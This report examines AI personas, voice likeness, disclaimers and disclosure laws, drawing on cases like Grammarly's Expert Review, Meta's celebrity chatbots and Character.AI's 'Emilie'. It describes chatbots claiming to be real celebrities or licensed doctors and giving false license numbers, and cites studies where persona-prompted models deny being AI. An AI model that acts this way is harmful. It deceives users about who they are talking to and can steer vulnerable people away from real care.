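Companies now sell surveys in which a language model plays the respondents. These are far cheaper than surveys of people, and some results are impressive. Benjamin Maier and colleagues (2025) had models write briefly whether they would buy a product, then used software to match each reply to a point on a rating scale. Across 57 surveys about personal care products, with 9,300 human responses, the method reached about 90% of the reliability that people achieve when they answer the same survey twice.

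Other results are much less encouraging. Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues (2025) built "digital twins" of real people from their earlier survey answers and compared them with those people in 19 new studies. The average correlation between a twin's answers and its human's was only about 0.2, and the twins' answers varied less than the humans'. Low variety is a serious fault in a confusion survey, which often has to detect a belief that one person in ten holds.

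A persona's voice is particularly difficult to ask a model about. A text-only model can't hear Tally, so somebody would have to describe the voice, and a description such as "warm, like a morning radio host" gives away much of the answer. A model that processes audio may still not hear what people hear, as Tang and Groh found with speaker-recognition software. If someone asked a model about Sky today, it could also mention Scarlett Johansson because its training data included thousands of articles about her complaint.

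The margin of error is also misleading. With 40,000 simulated people in each group, the formula would give a margin of about half a point on the 19-point result. But all of these people come from one model, and if it is wrong about people like Tally's users, running it again will repeat the error. The expert could also try many models and prompts and report only the most helpful result, so a court should ask to see every run.

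Simulated respondents are useful before the real survey because they can reveal an ambiguous question or an answer that doesn't fit the coding scheme, and their mistakes do no harm at that stage. Kessler shouldn't offer their answers as proof of what Tally's users believe unless somebody has shown that the same method predicts the results of real surveys about voices.

Language models can also answer a survey meant for people. Sean Westwood (2025) built an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of the checks researchers use to catch careless or automated answers. If the same bots answer in both the test and control groups without processing the clip, they will usually pull net confusion toward zero. If a tenth of each Tally group were bots that never named Kessler, the 19 points would come from the other nine-tenths, and net confusion among real people would be about 21 points.

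## Whether a label corrects the false belief

In the mid-1980s the video rental chain National Video ran magazine advertisements in which a professional double for Woody Allen posed as a customer. In one version, small print at the bottom credited the agency that had supplied a "celebrity double". Allen sued for false endorsement and won in 1985. Judge Constance Baker Motley thought few readers would notice the small print, and that those who did would learn the man in the picture wasn't Allen but could still believe Allen was involved with the chain.

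"This is an AI" leaves the same gap. A user who reads it learns that Scarlett Johansson isn't talking to her, but not whether Johansson recorded the voice, licensed it or approved of the product. For the hypothetical assistant Tally, whose voice resembles the radio presenter Joan Kessler's, a careful reader could draw these conclusions from different labels:

| Label | Is Kessler speaking? | Did she record or license the voice? | Does she endorse Tally? |
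|---|---|---|---|
| "AI-generated voice" | No | Unclear | Unclear |
| "Inspired by Joan Kessler" | Probably not | Unclear | Unclear |
| "Parody" | No, if the user sees a joke | Probably not | Probably not |
| "Not endorsed by Joan Kessler" | Unclear | Unclear | No |
| "AI voice. Joan Kessler did not record, license or approve it." | No | No | No |

Only the last label addresses all three beliefs. It also mentions Kessler to users who might never have thought of her, and she could still bring a publicity claim because such a claim doesn't depend on confusion.

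### Grammarly's Expert Review

In August 2025 the writing assistant Grammarly launched Expert Review, which commented on users' drafts under the names of real writers and scholars, including the novelist Stephen King and the journalists Julia Angwin and Kara Swisher. None of the people listed appears to have given permission, according to Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities* (2026).

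Julia Angwin's complaint against Superhuman, which owns Grammarly, describes what users saw (*Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc*, 2026). The software displayed "finding experts to review your piece", then "Applying ideas from Julia Angwin" with a short summary of her career. Her name appeared beside a passage of the draft with a brief comment, such as "Sharpen the opening". Clicking the comment showed a longer suggestion, a note that she had "inspired" it, and a button that inserted sample text into the draft. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that in Google Docs the suggestions looked like comments from real users.

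Superhuman published a disclaimer that addressed the relevant false beliefs, telling users that the names didn't indicate any affiliation with Grammarly or endorsement. But Casey Newton, in *Grammarly turned me into an AI editor against my will and I hate it*, reports that the disclaimer was a few hundred words down a support page. Newton, a technology journalist whose name the tool had also used, tried the tool on a colleague's draft. He saw Swisher's name in blue next to the text, with nothing beside it to show that software had written the advice.

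The marketing, however, suggested that real experts were involved. Newton quotes a promise of "insights from leading professionals, authors, and subject-matter experts". Grammarly's product page, *Expert Review*, promised something that "feels like having trusted expert reviewers by your side", although its FAQ explained that AI generated the suggestions. The listing in Superhuman's app store, also titled *Expert Review*, repeated the promise under the word "Verified". The badge meant that people had reviewed the software for quality and support, but a user could easily have taken it to mean that the experts were genuine.

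Users could much more easily have believed that the living experts, and the estates of the dead ones, had agreed to take part than that Stephen King was reading their essays. Few can have believed he was, because the comments arrived at once and some of the experts, such as the astronomer Carl Sagan, were dead. Licensed products of this kind do exist. John Kaag, a philosopher who recorded 30 hours of commentary on Thoreau's *Walden* for a chatbot made by the company Rebind, told Times Higher Education that Grammarly's use of scholars' names implied they had agreed to take part when they had not.

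Whether "inspired by" corrects that belief depends on who reads it. In the comments on *Super Fakehuman grammar everything advice*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, one reader argued that the phrase conventionally means that the person did not authorize the work, though he conceded that only insiders might read it that way. Another replied that Grammarly had gone further by attaching specific advice to specific authors. The second reader has the better argument, because a film "inspired by" a true story doesn't attribute each line of dialogue to a living person.

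The phrase also makes a factual claim, which may be false. Nilay Patel, the editor of The Verge, said he had never said anything like the headline advice that appeared under his name. *Sloppelgängers*, an essay in the newsletter The Present Age, reports that the author Benjamin Dreyer pasted in meaningless placeholder text and still received tips attributed to King. The Decoder reported that some links to the experts' supposed sources led to spam or unrelated pages. A label meant to prevent one false belief may therefore have created another, that the advice came from the expert's work.

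Angwin (2026) recounts in *Why I'm suing Grammarly* that the tool suggested opening a news article about hospital websites with an invented patient called Laura. A journalist who took that advice, thinking it reflected the methods of an award-winning investigative reporter, could lose her job.

### The lawsuit and the company's defence

Superhuman first responded to the criticism by letting experts opt out by email. This was of little use to people who didn't know they were included, and the company had published no list of names. On March 11, 2026, its chief executive, Shishir Mehrotra, announced that it was disabling the feature and said experts had made valid criticisms about how it misrepresented them.

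Angwin sued in New York the same day. She wants to represent everyone in the United States whose name the tool used without consent, which she estimates is at least hundreds of people. She alleges that Superhuman designed the tool so that customers would believe the experts were giving the feedback or were at least associated with the tool. But her claims are for unjust enrichment and violation of the right of publicity under New York and California law, so she can win without proving that anyone believed this.

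Mehrotra calls the claims "without merit". He told Patel in an interview that it was "quite a big stretch" to call the feature impersonation, because the product disclosed that the experts' work had only inspired the suggestions. He preferred to call it attribution. Another executive said Superhuman had never claimed the experts were directly involved. These defenses would be relevant to a claim of false endorsement, but not very good, since the clearest disclaimer was on a page most users had no reason to open. They are weaker against a claim that Superhuman sold a service using people's names without asking them.

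Mehrotra also said that the names came directly from popular language models, and that anyone could get the same result by asking a chatbot. Newton partly agrees, since chatbots will edit in his style on request and he isn't paid for that either. But who brings up the name matters for judging deception. A user who types "edit this the way Casey Newton would" knows that the idea was hers, while a user who finds Newton's name already in a paid tool has some reason to think the company arranged it. According to Grammarly's product page, users could also type in experts' names, but Newton found no way to choose a particular reviewer when he tested the tool.

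The case went to Judge John G. Koeltl. As of June 2026, Law360's case-tracking page, *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026), listed no coverage after the filing, and no ruling or settlement is known.

### Meta's celebrity chatbots

Some of Meta's chatbots claimed to be celebrities, whereas Grammarly's software never claimed to be Julia Angwin. In August 2025 the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz found dozens of flirtatious chatbots on Meta's apps that used the names and likenesses of stars including Taylor Swift, Anne Hathaway, Selena Gomez and Scarlett Johansson without permission. Users had made many of them with Meta's tools, but a Meta employee had made at least three, including two "parody" versions of Swift. During several weeks of testing, the bots often insisted that they were the real stars, and some suggested meeting in person.

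Meta spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters that Meta's rules banned direct impersonation but allowed celebrity characters labeled as parody. Some of the bots had no label. Meta deleted about a dozen bots, both labeled and unlabeled, shortly before the story appeared.

A "parody" label works when readers can see the joke, but a companion bot that flirts and plays Taylor Swift straight contains no joke about her. The conversation also contradicts the label. A user sees one word near the top of the screen, then reads message after message from "Taylor Swift" saying that she is real. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, doubted that the bots would qualify for the protection California law gives to work that transforms a celebrity's likeness into something new.

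Meta had also shown its users that celebrities license chatbots. In 2023 it launched AI characters with the faces of celebrities, including Kendall Jenner as "Billie" and Snoop Dogg as a "Dungeon Master". The Information reported that Meta was willing to pay one star up to $5 million. Meta dropped these characters in 2024, then added the licensed voices of Judi Dench, John Cena and others to its assistant. Someone who remembered Billie could see the "AI" label on a Swift bot and reasonably assume that Swift had a similar contract.

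### Experiments on disclaimers and AI labels

Trademark lawyers began to doubt disclaimers in the 1980s. Jacob Jacoby, a consumer psychologist, had tested 2,700 Americans on short television clips and found that they misunderstood about 30% of the content. In 1986 he and Robert Raskoff argued in The Trademark Reporter that disclaimers often fail because people don't notice them, don't understand them or miss the word "not".

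A survey about a fake beer advertisement shows that readers can miss a parody notice. In 1989 a humor magazine printed a mock advertisement for "Michelob Oily" on its back cover, with a tiny disclaimer along the side. Anheuser-Busch, which makes Michelob, sued, and its expert showed the page to about 300 beer drinkers in St. Louis. Almost none noticed the disclaimer, and three-quarters didn't see the page as satire. But only 6% thought it was a real Michelob advertisement, so most people didn't need the label to tell that it wasn't one. More than half thought the magazine needed permission to use the name, which may show only what they believed about the law.

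A label's position can matter as much as its size. Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans (2016) tracked people's eyes as they read an online article that was really an advertisement. About 90% looked at the disclosure label when it was in the middle of the text, 60% when it was at the bottom and 40% when it was at the top, where companies usually put it. The experiment had only 60 participants, so these figures are rough.

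Recent studies of AI labels are more encouraging about whether people take them in, and less so about whether it helps:

- Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues (2025) showed misleading AI-generated images to 7,579 Americans in two experiments. Every label they tested made people less likely to believe the claim that went with the image. Labels that mentioned only AI had little effect on whether people said they would engage with the post.
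- Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policy. Of those who saw a label naming an AI or a human author, 94.6% believed it. The arguments moved opinion by about 10 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference to that.
- Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky showed people deepfake videos of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. The confession still influenced many viewers who had read a warning that the video was fake and believed it.

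These experiments suggest that a short AI label can correct a belief about who or what produced the words. None of them tested whether viewers thought a real person had licensed or approved what they saw. A user who accepts that an AI wrote her Grammarly comments may still give them extra weight because Angwin's name is attached.

### Who has to prove that a label works

In 1987 the American cable channel Showtime used slogans such as "Showtime & HBO. It's Not Either/Or Anymore" to persuade viewers to subscribe to both channels. HBO sued, because viewers might think the two had merged or were promoting themselves together. The trial judge found confusion likely and barred Showtime from using the slogans without disclaimers.

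In *Home Box Office v Showtime*, the federal appeals court in New York set aside Showtime's permission to use disclaimers. It cited Jacoby and Raskoff's article, among other research, and held that Showtime had a heavy burden to produce evidence that its disclaimers would significantly reduce the confusion.

The reasoning is fair because HBO had already shown that the slogans were likely to mislead people, and Showtime was asking to keep using them. If Showtime's disclaimers failed, HBO would suffer the harm. Showtime had also chosen the wording and could easily have tested it. The same court had been more lenient earlier that year in a case where the risk of confusion was modest, so the burden depends partly on how serious that risk is.

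Whether an AI company has to prove that its label works can depend on the stage of the lawsuit. If Tally carried a label from its first day, the label is part of what users see, and Kessler has to prove that they are likely to be confused despite it. If she proves this and the company then offers a better label instead of changing the voice, the company should have to show that the new label works. Similarly, the injunction over Rihanna's T-shirt let Topshop rely on a notice only if it was clear.

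### Adding a label to the survey

The Tally survey can test a label with one more group of 400 people. They see the "Morning, early birds" post and hear Tally's voice, exactly as the main test group does, but the app's screen also shows the label at its real size and in its real place. Here are some invented results for "AI-generated voice":

| Answer | Tally, no label | Tally, labeled | Control voice, no label |
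|---|---|---|---|
| "It is her" | 22% | 8% | 7% |
| "She must have agreed" | 9% | 16% | 5% |
| Either | 31% | 24% | 12% |

The label almost eliminates the belief that Kessler is speaking. But many of those people now think she licensed an AI version of her voice, so the share of people with any false belief about her falls by only 7 points. With 400 people in each group, the 95% interval for that drop runs from about 1 to 13 points. A company that reported only the first row could say its label had worked, even though 24% of the people who saw it still held a false belief about her, twice the share in the control group.

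The remaining 12-point gap is a rougher estimate than the 7-point drop because the control group saw no label, and the word "AI" might make people think of licensing deals whichever voice they hear. If the company can afford it, a second extra group that hears the control voice and sees the label would test this.

The researcher shouldn't point the label out, since survey respondents already read more carefully than most users do. She can ask at the very end whether they noticed it. If the real label is on a support page, respondents should be free to open that page but shouldn't have to. If the label names Kessler, answers that mention her need careful coding, because someone who writes "not Joan Kessler" has understood the label. The researcher could also ask some respondents again a week later, when they may remember the name and forget the "not".

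### Labels without a screen

Users can't see a label on a smart speaker or a telephone call, so they have to hear it. In its 2013 guidance on digital advertising, the US Federal Trade Commission advised companies to correct a spoken claim with a spoken disclosure, at a volume and speed that people can follow.

The notice probably works best just before the persona first speaks, in a different voice. If Tally's own voice delivers it, listeners may be trying to remember where they have heard the voice instead of taking in the notice. One sentence is enough: "This is an AI voice, and Joan Kessler did not record or approve it." If hardly any users know Kessler, the company could instead say that the voice belongs to no public figure, as long as a survey shows that this works as well.

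Hearing the notice before every answer would drive people away, and they would soon stop listening to it. Repeating it when a new person starts using the device or someone switches to that voice makes more sense. The assistant should also give a full answer whenever a user asks who is speaking. A user who asks "Are you Joan Kessler?" should hear both that the assistant is an AI and that Kessler was not involved.

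Recordings need their own notice, because people who receive a clip never heard the notice on the device. For a product like NotebookLM, which makes audio files that users can share, the notice should be part of the file. A notice at the start is easy to cut off, so a long recording should repeat it partway through.

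## When users think they are dealing with a human

Suppose a wellness app offers a companion called Nora Field, with a stock photograph as its portrait. Nora tells users she grew up on an Ohio dairy farm and spent eleven years as a licensed nurse. Its voice doesn't resemble any famous person's, and no real nurse has that name. A lonely user could confide in Nora for months, believing that a woman in Ohio was reading every message.

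Joan Kessler could sue over Tally because its voice suggested her. Nora is an invented nurse who doesn't suggest any real person. She has no goodwill to damage or identity to exploit, so passing off and the right of publicity usually give no remedy. The deceived user couldn't bring either claim anyway, since both belong to the person imitated.

There are a few exceptions. The woman in the photograph might object if the release she signed didn't cover this use. An English professional body might have a passing off claim if Nora claimed to be a member, because membership can carry its own goodwill. A rival app that employs real nurses could sue for false advertising under the Lanham Act if it lost customers to an app that advertised Nora as human. But users themselves must rely mainly on rules about disclosure, professional licenses and consumer protection.

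### The rules and who enforces them

| Rule | In force since | What triggers it | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | August 2026 | An AI system is meant to interact directly with people, and it isn't obvious that it is AI | National authorities, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California's bot law | July 2019 | Someone uses a bot online to mislead a Californian about its artificial identity, and so deceive them about what it is telling them, to make a sale or influence a vote | Mainly public prosecutors, through the state's unfair competition law |
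| California's companion chatbot law | January 2026 | A reasonable person would be misled into thinking the companion is human | Injured users, who can claim at least $1,000 per violation |
| California's health-license law | January 2026 | An AI product or its advertising implies that the advice comes from a licensed human | The boards that license health professionals |
| New York's companion law | November 2025 | Any conversation with an AI companion | The state attorney general, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day |
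| New York's synthetic performer law | June 2026 | An advertiser knowingly uses an AI-made performer who isn't recognizable as any real one | The state, with penalties of $1,000 and then $5,000 |
| Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act | 1938, for deceptive practices | A claim or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) |

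Article 50(1) has applied since August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying parts of the Act, but within Article 50 it proposed delaying only the requirement for machine-readable marking of AI-generated content. Companies must give users the notice no later than their first interaction.

California's bot law is narrower than its reputation. Nora's operator would break it by intentionally deceiving people with the nursing story to sell them vitamins, but probably not by letting a free companion chat about cows. The companion chatbot law doesn't require intent to deceive, but it excludes bots that a business uses only for customer service, so it wouldn't cover a "Sarah from billing" on a helpline.

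The health-license law is about credentials, so a notice that Nora is an AI wouldn't necessarily excuse the claim that she is a nurse. New York's advertising law covers some cases that publicity rights don't, because it applies only when the performer isn't recognizable as a real performer. It would cover Nora's face in a video advertisement, but not in the app.

Section 5 is the broadest of these rules, and the FTC has applied similar reasoning to invented people before. In 2016 the operators of the dating site Ashley Madison paid $1.6 million to settle charges from the FTC and several states, including that they lured men into paid memberships with fake profiles of women. The FTC's case didn't depend on the site having taken a real woman's identity. But the FTC chooses which cases to bring and usually can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, and users can't sue under it.

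### Always disclose, or only when someone would be misled?

New York requires companion apps to tell users that they aren't communicating with a human, whatever the users already believe. The apps must do this at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours if it continues. For adults, California requires the notice only if a reasonable person would be misled. The EU's rule is in between, since the company must disclose that the system is AI unless the user's situation makes that obvious.

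These rules differ most when the evidence is mixed. Suppose a survey finds that 20% of Nora's adult users think a human is replying. In New York, the survey would make no difference. In the EU, the company would struggle to argue that users are obviously dealing with an AI if a fifth of them had missed it. In California, the company could argue that the other 80% are the reasonable users, and the user's lawyers would reply that a fifth of ordinary users is enough. A court might need the kind of survey evidence that Kessler would commission to decide whether the app should display one sentence, and that evidence takes a lot of work to produce.

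The reasonable person test also protects vulnerable users least, because someone who is confused, grieving or very ill may believe Nora is a real person when most people wouldn't. The FTC partly deals with this by judging a practice aimed at a particular group from the viewpoint of that group's ordinary members.

A duty to disclose every time also has problems. Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, point out in *Disclosure By Design* (2026) that Character.AI's "This is A.I." label is in small type, perhaps deliberately. A company could comply with such a label and inform hardly anyone. Requiring a notice from every shopkeeper in a video game would also be silly. But the stricter rule seems better for companions and telephone agents, because an unnecessary notice wastes only a few seconds of the user's time, while a missing one can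 do much more harm.

### Pennsylvania's case against Character.AI

On May 1, 2026, Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, whose site Character.AI lets people create characters and chat with them. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes how a state investigator searched the site for "psychiatry" and picked a character called Emilie, listed as a doctor of psychiatry. He said he felt sad, empty and tired all the time. Emilie mentioned depression and asked if he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked whether Emilie could assess if medication would help, the chatbot replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It claimed to have a degree from Imperial College London, seven years of practice and a Pennsylvania license, for which it gave an invalid number. By mid-April, users had interacted with Emilie about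 45,500 times.

The investigator asked leading questions and presumably wasn't fooled. That would make him a poor witness in a passing off case, but it matters less under Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act, which forbids anyone to practice medicine, or offer to, without a license. The state can seek an injunction without showing that any individual was harmed.

According to Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice*, Character.AI told reporters that its user-created characters are fictional. It said every chat carries prominent disclaimers that a character isn't a real person and that users shouldn't rely on it for professional advice. The law firm Dechert summarizes the resulting argument that a user who has been told a conversation is fiction can't reasonably claim to have relied on it.

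That would be a decent answer to a disappointed patient's claim, but it is a weaker answer to a licensing charge, because the state doesn't have to find anyone who relied on Emilie. Even with the disclaimer, a user could accept that Emilie is software and still think the license number meant some authority had approved it to give medical advice. And although a user created the character, the company's system generated the number.

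A New York bill, S7263A, would stop chatbot operators from escaping liability by telling consumers that the chatbot isn't human. Dechert reports that the bill passed the state senate on May 26, 2026, and then went to the Assembly. Seven states, including Illinois, Nevada and Tennessee, ban AI therapy chatbots (Ruder, 2026, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*).

A reporter for the news organization Spotlight PA repeated the Emilie test on five other sites (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI), either choosing a ready-made doctor or describing one for the site to generate. All five gave a false Pennsylvania medical license number when prompted, according to White (2026), *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose*. General-purpose assistants face related claims. One lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on treatment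 for his mental health, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*.

No ruling in Pennsylvania's case is known as of early December 2026, and the defendant, Character Technologies, may soon have little business left to operate. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reported that the company filed for bankruptcy on October 12, blaming "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". Bankruptcy pauses most lawsuits, but generally not a government's action to enforce its regulations, so Pennsylvania can probably still seek its injunction.

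The harder question is whom an injunction would bind. Smirks and Pangs won the auction for Character.ai with a bid of over $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The bankruptcy court has scheduled a hearing on the sale for December 7 and 8. Character.ai wants to sell its assets free of existing claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), and the buyer may argue that an order against the old owner doesn't apply to it. State attorneys general anticipated this problem and asked, in an October court notice summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), that any buyer remove characters that claim to be therapists, doctors or attorneys.

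### Whether models say they are AI

A user who wonders whether Nora is human can ask. Utah's general rule requires a business to disclose its AI if a consumer clearly asks whether they are dealing with one. Whether the user gets a true answer depends on the underlying language model and on the system prompt, the hidden instructions a company uses to set up its persona.

Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, gave sixteen open-weight models (models that anyone can download) four professional roles, then asked how they had acquired their knowledge and what its limits were. With no role, or as a plain AI assistant, the models acknowledged being AI in over 99.8% of answers. With a professional role, the average fell to 36.2%, ranging from 60.1% for a financial advisor to 24.0% for a neurosurgeon. When answering the first question, models in the neurosurgeon role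 disclosed that they were AI only 3.8% of the time. One described medical school, a six-year residency and thousands of operations.

Diep never asked "Are you an AI?", so a model could stay in its role without denying anything. Gausen and colleagues asked this question in twenty wordings. They tested six models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.3, with system prompts that ranged from "You are a helpful assistant" to instructions to play a 20-year-old woman called Jane who must never say she is AI.

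The AI Security Institute then ran a larger test, *RealityTest* (2026), with questions from 784 people in 49 countries. It covered 17 text models and 6 speech models in roles such as a bank's customer service agent or an AI companion. When asked directly about their identity, the text models disclosed that they were AI between 8% and 92% of the time, with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 at the top of that range. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 disclosed this 86% of the time and its older GPT-4o only 13%. The speech models ranged from 10% to 57%.

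The researchers also varied the instructions for the three best text models and the three best speech models. In both of the institute's studies, a single sentence from the company that deploys a model could almost silence it:

| Instructions to the model | Gausen and colleagues, six text models | *RealityTest*, six best models |
|---|---|---|
| No human role | Almost 100% for most models | 75–91% |
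| A role | Under 50% for most models | 52–78% |
| A role, and never say you are AI | Under 1.5% | 3–27% |

Both studies counted evasive answers as failures to disclose, so a model with a 10% disclosure rate didn't necessarily claim to be human the other 90% of the time. Some models did claim to be human, including one that answered, "No, I'm Marcus—just a regular guy." Models released since then may behave differently.

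In *RealityTest*, the wording of the question accounted for more of the variation in the text models' answers (26%) than the choice of model did (18%). A user who asks once, in the wrong words, may therefore get a misleading answer from a model that usually discloses that it is an AI.

Many people don't ask directly whether they are talking to an AI. When the researchers invited participants to find out, only 31% of the responses put the question plainly. Another 18% were personal questions, such as "Are you married?" Nora could answer that in character, and the user would be more convinced that Nora was human. People were especially reluctant to be direct in dating scenarios, probably because a real person might take offense.

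### Role-play that the user has chosen

Many people want a persona that stays in character. Someone writing a thriller with a chatbot, or practicing a difficult conversation with an imaginary boss, knows that no human is there. Constant reminders would spoil the fiction, which seems to harm no one.

Gausen and colleagues propose a compromise in which the model stays in its role unless a user directly asks whether it is human. They distinguish questions about role from questions about identity. The model may say yes to "Are you my girlfriend?", which is about its role, but it should answer "Are you a human?" truthfully. This lets users decide when to leave the fiction, and they can return to it afterward.

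Diep's results suggest that models can disclose that they are AI while assigned a human persona, at least some of the time. When Diep added "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" to the neurosurgeon prompt, disclosure rose from 22.7% to 66.6%. A general instruction to prioritize honesty raised it only to 26.2%. Telling the models that they were role-playing lowered it to 12.4%, so a company can't assume that telling a model it is playing a role will make it more likely to disclose that it is AI.

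The compromise doesn't protect users who never think to ask, as Gausen and colleagues acknowledge. It also assumes that users who chose a fiction continue to see it as one, and there is little evidence on how often they forget. *RealityTest* collected 356 reports of uncertainty from a survey and from Reddit, of which only 7 involved AI companions or therapy, while 277 involved customer service. But people who had completely forgotten wouldn't report being uncertain. *RealityTest* also tested conversations of up to twenty turns and found that models became more candid in some and less candid in others. Conversations of that length are about an evening's use of a companion, so they don't show what happens over a year.

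The person who created Emilie may have wanted a fictional psychiatrist, but that choice can't count as consent from everyone who later found the character by searching for "psychiatry". Most visitors to Character.AI probably understood what kind of site it was, but some may still have been looking for help. A person acting out a scene about depression can type the same words as a person who is depressed.

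A model often can't tell a user who is writing fiction from one who sincerely wants to know, so it should favor the one who might be sincere. If a novelist's detective asks a suspect "Are you human?", an honest reply briefly interrupts the scene, and the novelist can avoid that by explaining the scene beforehand. A sincere user who is told "yes" may keep trusting Nora's medical advice. The model should be even less willing to give a license number, because a story rarely needs one and a patient may take it as a reason not to see a doctor.

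## What a lab should do before and after launching a persona

If the company behind Tally could start again, before choosing a voice, no law would require most of what it should do to avoid misleading people about Joan Kessler. In the table, "law" means a court or regulator can enforce the duty, and "contract" means only the parties to an agreement can. Nobody can enforce a "voluntary" step, but a company that skips one may lack evidence it needs later.

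| Step | Failure it prevents | Sign that it has failed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a casting brief that names no target | Hiring an imitator | Someone sends round a clip of a star "for reference" | Voluntary, but deliberate imitation can break the law |
| Record why the company chose each voice | Having no answer when someone alleges imitation | Staff write the reasons after a complaint | Voluntary |
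| Take special care after a named person refuses | Giving her part to a substitute | The people she refused pick the next voice | Voluntary, with the same legal risk |
| Run a blind resemblance check | Launching a likeness that nobody at the company noticed | Users name the same person within days | Voluntary |
| Survey users, with a stopping rule | Launching a voice that misleads people | The company moves the limit after seeing the results | Voluntary |
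| Review the launch marketing | Turning a resemblance into an apparent endorsement | Reporters ask if the star is involved | Law |
| Set how the model answers questions about its identity | A persona that contradicts its own label | The model claims to be the star, or dodges | Law in many places for admitting to being an AI, otherwise mostly voluntary |
| Open a complaint route | Complaints that reach nobody who can act | The company first hears of a problem from the press | Mostly voluntary |
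| Decide who can withdraw the persona | Delay while executives argue | Nobody knows whose decision it is | Voluntary, unless a court orders it |

### Casting the voice

A casting brief should describe qualities. OpenAI's 2024 account lists several, including a voice that "feels timeless" and actors who came from diverse backgrounds or could speak multiple languages, and none of them describes a particular person. But a brief can identify someone without naming her, as "the woman you wake up to on public radio" would for Tally. The company could show the brief to ten people outside the project and ask whom it brings to mind. If several give the same name, it should rewrite the brief.

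For a fully synthetic voice, the text prompt replaces the brief. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) forbid customers to use Prompt-to-Voice, a feature that creates a voice from a written description, to reproduce anyone's voice without express consent. A prompt such as "warm American newsreader in her fifties" is probably harmless, unless the customer generates thousands of voices to find the one most like Kessler's. The company should therefore save its prompts, the number of voices it discarded and its reasons for choosing the one it kept.

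When a lab casts a human actor as the voice, it should record who listened to the candidates, what they liked and whether anyone mentioned a famous person. OpenAI's account gives the number of actors at each stage, but on the final choice it says only that an internal team reviewed the voices "from a product and research perspective", which wouldn't tell a jury why OpenAI chose Sky. A note saying "she sounds just like Kessler" would be damaging in court, so a cautious lawyer might advise writing less down. But without records, an innocent company would have to rely on its employees' memories to explain its choice.

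A company that wants a star to voice its product should finish casting the other voices before it approaches her. Having done so was among the best evidence OpenAI had in its defense. If the star refuses, the people who negotiated with her shouldn't choose any more voices or write the launch publicity. The company should also test how similar its existing voices are to hers. If it wants to ask her again, it should do so months before the launch, so that the new offer doesn't look like a last-minute attempt to get permission.

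### The performer's contract

According to Willison (2024), OpenAI made six preset voices for developers from 15-second samples recorded by professional actors. When so little audio is enough, limiting an actor's recording hours hardly protects her. The contract has to limit which products and advertising can use her voice, for how long, and with what alterations. New York law can void vague clauses about voice replicas, but elsewhere the contract may be her only protection.

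Agreements negotiated by SAG-AFTRA, the American screen actors' union, contain limits of this kind:

- The agreement that ended the 2023 Hollywood strike required a reasonably specific description of how a producer meant to use an actor's digital replica.
- A 2024 agreement with Narrativ, a company that matches actors with advertisers, let actors set their own price and approve each audio advertisement made with their replica.
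- The 2025 video game agreement let performers suspend their consent to new replica material during a strike.

These terms bind only companies that have agreed to them. OpenAI's casting call asked for nonunion actors, so the terms probably didn't cover the actress who recorded Sky.

The union's terms also mostly protect the performer whom a company copies, not a star who happens to sound like her. The 2023 agreement had one exception, which required a producer to get an actor's consent for a synthetic character with a recognizable feature of the actor's face if the producer's prompt included the actor's name and that feature. The exception covered eyes, noses, mouths and ears, but not voices.

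OpenAI said it paid its voice actors above top-of-market rates and would keep paying them for as long as its products used their voices. On that wording, an actress's payments could stop if a star complained and the company withdrew her voice, even though she had done nothing wrong. A fairer contract would pay her until the end of an agreed term and cover her legal costs if the star sued her too.

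### Testing before launch

A blind voice line-up tests whether a voice resembles a particular person, and before launch the company may not know whom to test for. It can start by playing the voice to likely users and asking whether it reminds them of anyone. If 3% of users would think of Kessler unprompted, the chance that none of 100 listeners mentions her is only about 5% (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The company can then run a line-up for any name that comes up more than once or twice. It can also use speaker-recognition software to search for close matches among well-known voices. OpenAI's account of its casting mentions no check for accidental resemblance.

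Some resemblances don't mislead anyone, so the next step is to survey users about what they believe. Before anyone answers, the company needs a stopping rule that fixes how many people it will ask and what result will stop the launch. For example, it might launch Tally only if the whole 95% interval for net confusion is below 5 points. Suppose 10% of the test group and 8% of the control group think Kessler is involved. With 400 people in each group, the interval runs from about -2 to 6 points, so Tally fails. If each group had 1,000 people, the same percentages would give an interval of about -0.5 to 4.5, and Tally would pass.

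The company should choose the larger sample at the start, because if it failed with 400 people, it would be tempted to keep adding more until it passed. If the true figure were exactly 5 points, checking the results once would wrongly clear the voice about 2.5% of the time. Checking five times as the answers came in, and stopping at the first passing result, would raise that to about 7%.

The limit of 5 points is a judgment, and a product with very many users might need a stricter one.

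Testing creates a legal risk, because if a company finds a strong resemblance and launches anyway, the test results are evidence that it knew. This gives companies a reason not to test, which courts could weaken by giving credit to those that test and act on the results. Even without that credit, testing is worthwhile for a company that is willing to change the voice, because replacing a voice before launch is inexpensive.

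### The launch and the model's answers

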